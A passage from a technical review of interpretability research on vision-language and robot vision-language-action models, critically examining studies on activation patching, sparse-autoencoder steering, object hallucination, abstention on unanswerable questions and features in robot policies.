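Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, came closer to this by keeping the picture fixed and changing the question. They used 469 recoloured objects from the same dataset. For a picture of a blue strawberry, for example, they asked either what colour the strawberry is here or what colour a strawberry usually is. Five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families answered the first question well. They answered the second correctly only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, because they often gave the colour in the picture. This error is the opposite of the banana error and was far more common in these models.

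For the patching, they kept only the pictures on which a model answered both questions correctly. They copied the vector at the answer position from one run to the other, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference in scores carried over. The answers changed, and most of the effect built up over a stretch of 7 to 16 layers that began between 52% and 76% of the way through the network. Patching the answer position therefore works in multimodal models if the layer is late enough. It has to work at the last layer, because only the output step remains, so the useful result is the depth at which the effect begins.

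Lietzow and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible. They selected between 2.5% and 4.8% of each model's heads and set those heads' output at the answer position to zero. After this, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour switched to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture changed. The second result is a good control for general damage because it uses the same heads and pictures.

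Lietzow and colleagues infer that models report what is in the image by default and need these heads to answer from stored knowledge instead. Alternatively, the heads might only carry the word "usually" to the answer position, and a model that lost this word would name the colour in the image. Some of the heads write the answer word directly, which fits the first explanation better, while others only redirect attention. In either case, the experiment explains how a model answers when asked for the usual colour. A model that answers "yellow" to a plain question about a blue banana might do so for another reason.

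Li and colleagues patched six models and found in each a narrow band of layers that determines whether the model answers from the picture or from its own knowledge. The depth of the band differs by architecture. They had first fine-tuned the models to follow the instructions "Consider only the image" and "Ignore the image", because the original models followed both instructions too rarely to give enough examples. This fine-tuning may have made the band more distinct, or even created it.

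### Steering towards the picture

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to correct the colour errors by steering three of their models in two ways. The simpler one adds a multiple of the difference-in-means vector, from original to recoloured pictures, at every position. The other uses a sparse autoencoder with four times as many features as coordinates. The researchers selected the 50 features that were most elevated on recoloured pictures, which they call visual features, and the 50 most elevated on originals, which they call prior features. While the model answers, they average its vectors over all positions, encode the average as *z*, raise the visual features by a fixed amount and lower the prior features, though never below zero. With *z′* for the edited activations and *D* for the decoder matrix, the change is

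δ = Dz′ − Dz

h′ = h + δ

and they add the same δ to the vector *h* at every position.

This is the residual formulation, which keeps whatever the dictionary does not reconstruct, just as restoring the reconstruction error after an ablation does. In pilot runs, replacing the vectors with their reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%.

The table shows the best result for each model on 293 objects that the researchers hadn't used to build the directions.

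| Model | Accuracy before | Difference-in-means | Fixed / broken | Sparse autoencoder | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | +1.4 points | 6 / 2 | +2.0 points | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | +3.4 points | 16 / 6 | +3.8 points | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | +3.4 points | 11 / 1 | +2.0 points | 8 / 2 |

The largest gain, 3.8 points, came from fixing 14 answers and breaking 3. That is one more correct answer than the simpler method got on the same model, and the simpler method did better on Qwen2-VL. The researchers tried five layers per model and several strengths at each layer. If they used these same 293 objects to pick the best combination, the gains are overestimates.

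The researchers credit the autoencoder's advantage to its 50 separate directions. But raising 50 features by the same amount adds the same vector every time, the sum of their directions. Only the effect of lowering the prior features can vary with the picture. The dictionary is also doubtful because it could have memorised its training data. For LLaVA-1.5, it has 16,384 features, and the researchers trained it on averaged vectors from about 200 examples.

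The direction's meaning is also unclear. It is the difference between recoloured and ordinary objects, averaged over all colours, so it can't stand for "blue". It may represent something like "this object looks unusual", which would help on a test made of unusual objects. A test on ordinary yellow bananas would show whether the steered model still calls them yellow.

Steering worked best in the first few layers. In InternVL2, the simple method gained 3.4 points at layer 3 and nothing at layer 19. The researchers' explanation is that steering has to happen before competition between the answers develops. But in their own patching experiments, replacing the image tokens at layer 19 changed about half of the answers. The colour could still be changed at that layer, so the steering direction or its strength was probably wrong for it.

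### Yes-or-no questions about objects

Models also make mistakes about whether an object is in the picture. Naming an object that isn't there is called object hallucination. A common test for it, POPE, consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" In its hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture.

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) collected 200 errors on this test from each of three models and applied the logit lens at the last text position. Zhang counted an error as "encoded" if the right answer was the top word at any layer in a middle range of the network, which was true of 68.5% to 91.0% of errors. Patching those layers changed almost no answers. Zhang concluded that the middle layers hold the right answer and that it has no causal effect on the output, but neither claim is secure.

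A layer that favours "yes" regardless of the picture will be right on every yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "yes". The last column of the table gives the share of errors in which the model wrongly answered "no", which is therefore the share in which such a layer would seem to encode the correct answer.

| Model | Errors where a middle layer favoured the right answer | Errors that were a wrong "no" |
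|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% | 79% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% | 42% |

For LLaVA the two figures are nearly the same. Zhang also reports that across all models and benchmarks, the middle layers favoured the right answer in 95% to 100% of wrong "no" answers and in fewer than 5% of wrong "yes" answers. A constant lean towards "yes" would produce exactly this pattern.

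The other two models are harder to judge because their numbers are inconsistent. If fewer than 5% of InternVL3's wrong "yes" answers had the right answer in the middle layers, its overall rate could be at most about 45%, not 68.5%. Some of the gap may arise because Zhang's runs used different ranges of layers. Applying the logit lens to photographs with the object removed, or to a blank image, would show directly whether the middle layers favour "yes" without any evidence.

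A second experiment suggests the same thing. Zhang used the logit lens to read LLaVA's word scores at layer 12 and added them to the model's final scores. This corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers classed as encoded and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. It also corrected 6 of the 7 wrong "no" answers for which no middle layer had favoured "yes". Adding a constant to the "yes" score would have much the same effect. It would also turn correct "no" answers into wrong "yes" answers, and Zhang acknowledges that applying one intervention to the whole benchmark doesn't raise accuracy.

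### A donor with nothing new to give

The patching has a different problem. Zhang required the donor to be a question that the model had answered correctly and whose correct answer was the opposite of the receiver's. If there is a chair in the picture and the model wrongly answers "no", the donor's answer must also be "no".

If the patched layer completely controlled the output, the patch would carry over a "no" and the output would stay the same. We would therefore expect no change whether or not the layer matters. Zhang chose these pairs to prevent a donor with the right answer from simply transferring it to the receiver. But activation patching is supposed to test whether a layer's state can transfer its answer.

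Another reason one third of the patches couldn't have had any effect is that they copied the vector at the first position of the prompt. That position can't attend to anything after it, so its vector is the same in every run, whatever the picture or the question. Another third replaced only the last of several hundred image tokens.

Patching whole layers changed 0 of 50 answers for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen and at most 1 of 50 at any one place for InternVL3. For Qwen, Zhang also patched single attention heads and reports no changes in 12,600 attempts. Zhang describes these attempts as covering 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs, which would make 100,800, so the real extent of the search is unclear.

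Patching one head, head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3, did change answers, 13 of 50 in one sample and 16 of 50 in a second. Random noise of the same size changed 7 of 50, and patching a neighbouring head changed none. The donors held the answer the model had already given, so the patch can't have changed answers by copying the donors' answer. It may have removed something that was supporting the wrong answer, or it may have disturbed a sensitive part of the model. The head attends almost entirely to its own position, and its output favours neither "yes" nor "no".

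A fair test would use a donor with the answer "yes", preferably about the same kind of object in a clearer photograph, patch it in at every layer, and record the change in the two scores. Until someone runs that test, the existing experiment is no evidence against a causal role for the middle layers. Veikherman and colleagues also found evidence in most errors about colours, materials and shapes. Their estimates don't share the weakness about "yes", because their probes checked for a particular property at the object's own image tokens.

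### Steering against invented objects

Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, used yes-or-no questions to choose a feature for steering. They asked 10,000 questions about objects, half of them present and half absent, and compared how often each feature of a sparse autoencoder fired when the model was right and when it was wrong:

separation = (share of right answers with the feature active) − (share of wrong answers with it active)

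The researchers called the feature with the highest separation the "visual understanding feature". In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.93. They strengthened it at the prompt positions and had the model describe 500 photographs. They also tested it on POPE.

| Model | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that were invented | Accuracy on the hardest POPE questions |
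|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2% → 21.4% | 7.9% → 5.4% | 85.90% → 86.37% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 34.2% → 28.0% | 9.0% → 7.0% | 84.67% → 84.80% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0% → 20.2% | 7.2% → 5.9% | 86.70% → 85.17% |

In LLaVA-1.6, steering with random features left the share of captions with an invented object at 31.0%, while steering with the feature most associated with wrong answers raised it to 38.0%. The chosen feature therefore has a real and specific effect on captions. The gains were tiny on yes-or-no questions, which the researchers had used to select the feature, and Qwen2-VL got worse on the hardest ones.

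The captions may have improved partly because they were shorter. With LLaVA-NeXT, the average caption shrank from 215 to 174 tokens, and a caption that mentions fewer objects is less likely to include an invented one. A rival method tested on the same model had the lowest share of captions with an invented object, 21.4%, and its captions averaged 60 tokens. The share of *mentioned* objects that were invented partly corrects for length. In Qwen2-VL, this share fell by less than a fifth while the share of captions with an invented object halved, which suggests that the steered model's captions also mentioned fewer objects.

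In LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, the researchers set the feature to a fixed value and passed on the edited reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. The large drop for Qwen2-VL therefore combines the effects of the edit and the reconstruction error. Comparing the result with an unedited reconstruction would have been an easy way to separate them.

The effect also depends on the settings. At layer 24 of LLaVA-1.6, a strength of 15 gave the result in the table, while a strength of 5 gave 32.2%, slightly worse than no steering. At layer 8, even a strength of 3 corrupted the output. Steering with the top three features instead of one gave 30.2%, losing nearly all of the gain. If these features represented visual understanding, adding more of them shouldn't cancel the benefit.

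The feature's name is a guess, because the feature fires when the model is about to answer correctly, which could reflect attention to the image but also an easy picture or a confident model. Park and colleagues report that steering increased attention to the image tokens, which supports their interpretation. They also checked for the bias that is a problem in Zhang's study. Among the POPE answers that steering corrected, 37 went from "yes" to "no" and 41 from "no" to "yes", so the feature doesn't just push towards one answer. On MM-Vet, a test of broader skills, the steered LLaVA-1.6 scored higher on reading text in pictures (42.0 against 36.5) but lower on questions that need knowledge (30.5 against 33.6).

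### Failures of sight and failures of knowledge

To answer a question such as "In what country is this building?", a model must see the picture correctly, know the relevant fact and connect the two. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of four open models on such questions. They used 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals, after removing every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white picture.

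Their sorting relies only on the model's answers. They first named the correct entity and asked whether the picture showed it, then did the same for three wrong entities. The model had to answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the other three, so a bias towards "yes" couldn't pass for recognition, and random guessing would succeed only one time in 16. If the model recognised the entity but had got the original question wrong, they asked that question again with the entity's name in it. A correct answer meant that the model had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture, while another wrong answer meant that it probably hadn't stored the fact.

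| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't recognise the entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Recognised it, knew the fact only when given the name | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Recognised it, didn't know the fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

The ranges cover the four models, and the remaining questions are those they answered correctly. Missing knowledge was usually the largest group, but the recognition test probably inflates it. The test used wrong names drawn at random from the same broad class, such as another mammal. A model that can tell an antelope from a bear would therefore often pass without being able to identify the kind of antelope, and its wrong answer to the factual question would count as missing knowledge. The middle row is closest to the blue banana, since the model can identify what is in the image and has the fact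 but still answers incorrectly.

Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict these outcomes before the model starts its answer. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. Random guessing would score the percentage of examples that are positive.

| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the entity | 86.7 | 74.5 |
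| Whether damage to the image or an unfamiliar entity is to blame | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether a recognised entity leads to a right answer | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether the fact is missing or only out of reach | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because the two groups of pictures also differed in quality. To create failures of sight, the researchers blurred pictures, compressed them and added noise until the model stopped recognising the entity, whereas the unfamiliar entities were shown in clean photographs. A probe that detects blur could therefore separate the groups without any information about recognition. A harder test would include damaged pictures in which the model still recognises the entity.

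The probe for missing facts may look almost useless only because two of the baselines were swapped. The researchers balanced the two groups in the second row, so random guessing should score about 50 there. In the last row, facts the model has but can't reach make up roughly a third of the cases, which would fit a baseline near 31. If the baselines were swapped, the probe detects a real difference between facts the model lacks and facts it can't reach.

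The best probe position depended on the task. It was the last image token for the first two predictions and the final prompt tokens for the other two. This makes sense because an image token that comes before the question can encode a building's identity but not what the user wants to know about it.

Finally, Vo and colleagues used the predictions to choose a remedy for each question. GPT-5, a much stronger model, then repaired the picture, named the entity, put the name into the question or supplied the missing fact. Accuracy rose by between 30.8 and 39.3 points. Most of the gain usually came from the supplied facts, so it largely reflects what GPT-5 knows. Supplying GPT-5's facts with every question, regardless of the prediction, would show how much the predictions contribute.

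## Declining to answer an unanswerable question

A model should decline a question that cannot be answered from the picture, such as what colour the dog's collar is when the photograph shows no dog. Models rarely do this unprompted. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, asked eight open models about ordinary photographs without warning them that some questions were unanswerable. On average, the models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions. When He and Chen asked directly whether the picture was enough to answer the question, the same models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones.

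In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to make LLaVA-1.6-7B decline to answer more often by steering. They looked for features of the model's decision to decline ("abstention") or answer ("commitment"). By contrast, the features in earlier sections mostly stood for something in the picture, and even SAVE chose its feature for its link to seeing objects correctly.

### Finding the features

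They started with 5,000 answerable questions from GQA and made four unanswerable versions of each. One paired the question with a different photograph. Another asked about an object that wasn't in the picture, and a third contained a false assumption about the scene. The last kept the picture and question but replaced the right answer among the options with a wrong one. Every question had four lettered options, with "Unanswerable" assigned to a random letter.

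They ran the model on all 25,000 questions and recorded activations at the answer position, using the dictionaries that Rajaram and colleagues had trained for LLaVA. They kept only the cases where the model chose correctly, meaning "Unanswerable" for an altered question and the right answer for an original one. The model often answers altered questions anyway, and in those cases its activations wouldn't show it declining.

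Two scores ranked the features. The first is the mean difference:

difference = (average activation in abstention cases) − (average activation in commitment cases)

The second is the AUROC (called AUC in the previous section), which measures how well the feature's activation separates the two kinds of case. Features with a large positive difference and a high AUROC count as abstention features, and those more active in commitment cases count as commitment features. The best abstention feature had an AUROC of 0.872 at layer 16 and 0.998 at layer 24. Repeating the search with three random seeds gave the same top five features of each kind at both layers.

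### Steering with a gate

With *d* for a feature's direction, rescaled to length one, the steering vector is

v = α (sum of *d* over abstention features − sum of *d* over commitment features)

h′ = h + g·v

where α is the strength and *g* is a gate between 0 and 1. The main experiments use three features of each kind and add the vector at every prompt position, including the image tokens.

The gate limits steering to inputs on which the abstention features already fire. If *u* is their average activation at the answer position, then

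g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − τ)/T))

Hasanov and colleagues set τ halfway between the average *u* of the abstention cases and that of the commitment cases, and *T* to a quarter of the distance between them. (*u* − τ)/*T* is therefore 2 for a typical abstention case and −2 for a typical commitment case, which gives gate values of 0.88 and 0.12. The abstention case thus gets about seven times the push. The researchers report no ablation that removes the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

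### Results by type of question

They tested the method on two benchmarks that provide an explicit option to decline. *UNK-VQA* (2023) alters existing questions or their pictures, for example by replacing a word or masking an object. MM-UPD, from *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024), pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable one, in which the right option is missing, all the options are irrelevant to the question, or the question does not fit the picture.

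The simplest alternative to steering is to prompt the model to decline when the picture doesn't contain enough information to answer. Another is to let the model answer, then discard the answer if a confidence score is too low. This score can be the probability of the answer's tokens, or the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. A third is to add a fixed bias to the score of the abstention option. Dense steering applies the steering formula to the raw activations, without a dictionary.

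In the table, the UNK-VQA score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. For MM-UPD, a pair counts as correct only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and declines the unsolvable one. All values are percentages.

| Method | UNK-VQA | Right option missing | Irrelevant options | Mismatched picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
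| Prompt to decline | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Threshold on "True" | 37.3 | 38.7 | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Threshold on answer probability | 36.7 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 |
| Bias on abstention option | 36.3 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Dense steering | 38.2 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Dr. No | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

Dr. No did best on UNK-VQA and on mismatched pictures. Averaged over the three MM-UPD types, it scored 44.4%, below the 48.1% scored by thresholding answer probability, mainly because it did much worse when the right option was missing. The prompt failed on UNK-VQA because the model declined almost everything and got only 6.1% of the answerable questions right.

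On UNK-VQA, steering raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered it on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. Turning a random 16% of the model's answers into refusals would have lowered accuracy on answerable questions by the same 6 points and raised it on unanswerable ones to 43.9%. So only about 6 of the 17 points gained on unanswerable questions come from declining the right questions. By the same calculation, the threshold on answer probability was no better than refusing at random.

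### What the dictionary adds

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No scores 0.5 points above dense steering and 2.4 above the bias. But these methods trade accuracy on answerable questions against accuracy on unanswerable ones, so it's fairer to compare them where they get about the same share of answerable questions right. Hasanov and colleagues tested different strengths, which makes this comparison possible.

| Method and setting | Answerable | Unanswerable |
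|---|---|---|
| Dr. No, strength 3 | 33.4% | 44.8% |
| Dense steering, strength 3 | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Dr. No, strength 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% |
| Bias of 2.0 | 29.4% | 53.8% |

At these points the dictionary adds almost nothing, but it helps compared with dense steering at higher strengths. When dense steering reached about 50% on unanswerable questions, it fell to 27.5% on answerable ones, while Dr. No stayed at 31.5%. A smaller bias of 1.0, the setting in the main results, did clearly worse than Dr. No.

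On MM-UPD, Dr. No beat dense steering on all three types of question, by 2.8 to 5.5 points, but the 95% interval for Dr. No's average runs from 38.4% to 46.9%, which includes dense steering's 40.2%. The bias did better than Dr. No when the right option was missing and slightly worse when the options were irrelevant. The bias's result for mismatched pictures can't be right, because the model declined 78.1% of these questions without any intervention but only 56.3% with a small bias towards declining. Raising an option's score can't make the model choose it less often, so something else must have differed in that run.

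The choice of features matters. Steering with random features from the dictionary scored 35.6% on UNK-VQA and 38.1% on MM-UPD, about the same as no steering. This control is fair because every direction has length one, so the random edits were probably similar in size to the edits with the selected features.

### Missing evidence or the chosen option

An abstention feature might respond to missing evidence, or it might only reflect that the model is about to choose the option to decline. These are hard to separate because Hasanov and colleagues selected only unanswerable questions that the model declined and answerable questions for which it chose an answer. A feature that tracked either the missing evidence or the upcoming choice would therefore score well. Unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway could separate the two, but the selection discarded them.

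Assigning the "Unanswerable" option to a random letter rules out a feature for a particular letter, such as D, but not a feature for choosing to decline, whatever the letter.

Hasanov and colleagues also reworded the option in two ways and report that steering improved the harmonic mean by 3.3 to 3.6 points with every wording. Their accuracies for "The image does not provide enough information" contradict this. The unsteered model's accuracies of 32.9% and 46.1% give a harmonic mean of 38.4%, not the reported 34.8%. The steered model's accuracies of 25.6% and 63.0% give 36.4%, not 38.4%. If the accuracies are correct, steering made the result worse with this wording, and rewording the option alone worked nearly as well as Dr. No. Even without this problem, a feature for declining would work with any wording that means the same.

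Transfer to new benchmarks also doesn't settle whether the features found on GQA track unanswerability or only the model's upcoming choice to decline. They detected unsolvable questions in MM-UPD well when the options were irrelevant or the picture didn't match the question, but poorly when the right option was missing. The unsteered model declined 65.3% of the questions with irrelevant options, 78.1% of those with mismatched pictures and 32.3% of those missing the right option. A feature that only reflected the upcoming choice would also be a poor detector in the last case, because the model seldom declines there.

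MM-UPD is a weak test of whether a method uses visual evidence. He and Chen trained a classifier on the question and options without the picture. It recognised questions with a missing option 99.8% of the time and those with irrelevant options 98.1% of the time, but it was at chance on mismatched pictures and near chance on UNK-VQA. Dr. No's gains on mismatched pictures and UNK-VQA are therefore the best sign that its features depend on how the picture relates to the question.

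He and Chen provide better evidence that a model can represent that evidence is missing without choosing to decline. They built a benchmark from unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. They then computed a difference-in-means direction at the answer position of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.947. Open models asked in this way almost always answer, so the upcoming choice to answer or decline can't explain most of the separation. This shows that the model represents the information, but not that the information affects the answer or that Dr. No's features carry it. Measuring those features on unanswerable questions that LLaVA answers would be a direct test.

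A model's heavy reliance on the picture also doesn't show that the picture contains enough evidence to answer the question. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) covered the part of the picture relevant to each UNK-VQA question. InstructBLIP's confidence in its answer fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they covered a random area of the same size. But the size of the drop predicted answerability no better than chance (AUROC 0.500).

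Work on text models suggests how a model can have a signal that evidence is missing and still answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models and found some attention heads and feed-forward layers that push towards answering and others that push towards declining. Those that push towards declining tend to act later, and are often too weak to reverse a preference for answering. Before generating any text, the models favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

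### One signal or several

Steering LLaVA's abstention features reduced the number of unanswerable questions it answered instead of declining by 35% when the options were irrelevant and 30% when the picture didn't match the question, but only 13% when the right option was missing. If the features measured a single internal signal for "I cannot tell", steering should work about equally well on every type. The difference makes sense if the types require different computations. To notice that a question about a dog doesn't fit a picture of a kitchen, the model must compare the question with the picture. If the dog is there and brown but "brown" isn't among the options, the model must work out the answer and then find that no option matches it.

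The selection of examples could also produce this pattern. If the model seldom declined GQA questions with a missing answer, few of those questions passed the filter, and the features mostly reflect the other types. The gate adds to the problem because it weakens steering wherever those features don't fire. Finding features for each type separately and steering without the gate would show how much of the difference remains.

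Hasanov and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller multimodal model. When the right option was missing, steering raised its MM-UPD score from 37.7% to 52.2%, so this type of question isn't always resistant to steering. On mismatched pictures, where Dr. No had done best in LLaVA, it scored 50.7%, below the 55.9% achieved with a confidence threshold.

They then steered Qwen on text-only problems, using features they had found on mathematical word problems. Qwen wrote out its responses and another model judged whether it had declined, so these features can't merely represent choosing a lettered option. Averaged over three sets of mathematical problems, the harmonic mean rose from 71.1% to 77.6%, compared with 76.1% for the best confidence threshold. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, it fell slightly from 61.1%. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that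 the missing fact becomes apparent only as the model works through the passages, after the point where they measured the features. The unsteered model also already declined 83.3% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions, which left less room for improvement.

Other results from text models are mixed. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found one direction per training set that transferred well to new datasets. The share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier. But they chose the direction by how much it raised the probability of the first token of "unanswerable", so it may represent the act of declining more than the reason for it. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched Gemma 2's dictionaries for answerability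 features. Features that worked on one dataset often failed on another, even when the same dictionary contained a different feature that worked on the second dataset.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compared directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. The cosine similarities were 0.09 to 0.19, yet steering along one direction often changed how the model handled another kind of question. A plausible explanation is that separate signals for different problems feed into a partly shared mechanism for declining. If so, steering that mechanism would make the model decline more questions of every kind, but choosing which questions to decline would still depend on the separate signals. A gate built from one signal would miss the problems indicated by the others.

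## Robot models that turn images into actions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into motor commands for a robot. Its decision is a movement, rather than the word or option letter of the earlier cases, so researchers can measure the effect of an edit in centimetres or in tasks completed.

OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, uses a single language model for perception and action. It writes each movement as seven tokens, which set the change in the hand's position and rotation and the state of the gripper. Each token selects one of 256 bins. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate network for actions, called the action expert. A multimodal model, PaliGemma, processes the images and the instruction, and the expert reads from it at every layer. The expert starts from random numbers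 and refines them in ten steps into a plan of 50 movements. The robot carries out part of the plan, takes new pictures and runs the model again.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) showed that people can steer such models without retraining them. It matched activity in the feed-forward layers to words and found directions for properties such as speed. It then used these directions to change the behaviour of OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in simulation and on a real robot arm. Some later studies used sparse autoencoders instead.

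### Averaging over positions

*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, which first appeared in March 2026, compares five vision-language-action models and ACT, a small model without language used as a control. The revised version covers more than 420,000 episodes, with individual records for over 394,000. Most episodes took place in LIBERO and other simulated benchmarks. The researchers trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, covering every layer of the models' language and action networks. Nearly all of them take the residual stream as input, but those for SmolVLA, a small model with an action expert, take only the output of the feed-forward step.

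Some of these autoencoders processed each position separately, while others processed the average over all positions and wrote the same rebuilt vector back to each one. Averaging is a problem when different positions hold different parts of a plan. Suppose one direction controls the gripper, with −1 for open and +1 for closed. If the plan keeps the gripper open for 25 movements and closed for the next 25, the average is 0. An autoencoder can rebuild that average perfectly and still give all 50 positions a value of 0, which means neither open nor closed.

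The table shows how often the robot completed its task when the rebuilt vectors replaced the originals.

| Model | No dictionary | Each position separately | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, action network | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

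On the longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 69.9% of 2,500 episodes when the researchers kept positions separate and in 0.4% when they averaged them. The averaged dictionaries had a low reconstruction error, presumably because the researchers measured it against the averaged vector. But averaging did little harm in SmolVLA and GR00T, and X-VLA did better with it. In OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous values instead of bins, performance no longer collapsed when the researchers added the reconstruction as a correction instead of replacing the vector with it, probably because this preserved the differences between positions.

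The original OpenVLA is even more fragile. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) processed every position separately and captured 99.9% of the variance at layer 16, yet the robot's success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. At the last layer, the success rate was 34.8%. A small error can push a token into the wrong bin, and the resulting movement affects everything the robot does next.

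### Removing one concept at a time

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* identified features for concepts, such as an object or a kind of motion, by comparing activations between tasks that involve the concept and tasks that don't. It then removed features across more than 15,000 concept-task pairs. The share of removals with no effect on task success was 28% in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5, 59% in GR00T, 82% in X-VLA and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT.

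If removing a feature has no effect, the model may still use the concept, and a large effect is also hard to interpret. At most layers of the action networks in π0.5 and GR00T, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. If the robot can't move its arm without a feature labelled "bowl", removing that feature will make it fail the bowl task even if the feature has nothing to do with bowls. According to the paper's first version, its intervention method also inflated several of the ablation results for π0.5.

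### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues started from the robot's movements instead of a list of concepts. They recorded the path of the robot's hand and kept the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, approximated it within a set error. These points tend to fall at moments such as a grasp or a release. They grouped the points by what the camera showed, the robot's state and how far the task had progressed, and kept groups that occurred in at least half of a task's episodes.

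They then scored each feature by how its activation changed around these moments, giving high scores to features that spiked, switched on or switched off. For comparison, they ranked features by average activation over the whole task and picked others at random. They removed the top features one at a time and added back the reconstruction error. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO.

| Where they removed the feature | No removal | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
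|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, PaliGemma, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, removing features linked to events did much more harm than removing the most active features, so the link to events helps identify features that matter. In π0.5's action expert, removing any very active feature was enough to ruin the task, so the event score didn't help identify important features. Removing single features from PaliGemma barely affected success at any layer tested.

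These features may not be specific to the events they were selected for. In OpenVLA and the action expert, removing them hurt performance on other tasks about as much as on the task where the researchers had found them. A feature that activates at a grasp may therefore help control the arm in general. The method also misses events that don't change the hand's path, such as an object slipping.

### General features and memorised episodes

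A feature that fires at a grasp could respond to grasping in general or to one familiar kitchen scene. Jin and colleagues' requirement that an event recur within a task doesn't separate these possibilities, because episodes of the same task look alike. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, addressed this question directly. For each feature, they measured

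- *c*, the share of episodes in which it fires
- *o*, how many times it switches on in those episodes
- *a*, its average peak activation
- *r*, how long it stays on each time, as a share of the episode.

They labelled 15 features as general and 15 as memorised by watching recordings next to the activations, then fitted a classifier. For LIBERO, the probability that a feature is general is

P = σ(−4.20 + 1.89*o* + 1.80*c* + 0.52*a* − 0.36*r*)

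where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). A feature that fires twice in every episode, for a tenth of the episode each time and with a peak of 1, gets 0.87. One that fires once in 5% of episodes and stays on for 80% of the time, with the same peak, gets 0.12.

By this measure, 97.4% of the features in the PaliGemma part of π0.5 were memorised after training on LIBERO, compared with 89.2% after training on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings from many places. OpenVLA's share was 99.6%. Swann and colleagues conclude that more varied training data produces more general features.

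The percentages are less certain. The classifier labels every feature as general or memorised, even those with no clear meaning, which made up about a fifth of a hand-checked sample. It also gives lower scores to features for events that happen only once per episode. If the first feature in the example still fired in every episode, but once instead of twice, its score would fall to 0.49. A real feature for completing the task scored only 0.58. The classifier identified all 30 labelled examples correctly, but this is a weak test because the labelling rules used some of the same measures as the classifier and the researchers left out ambiguous features.

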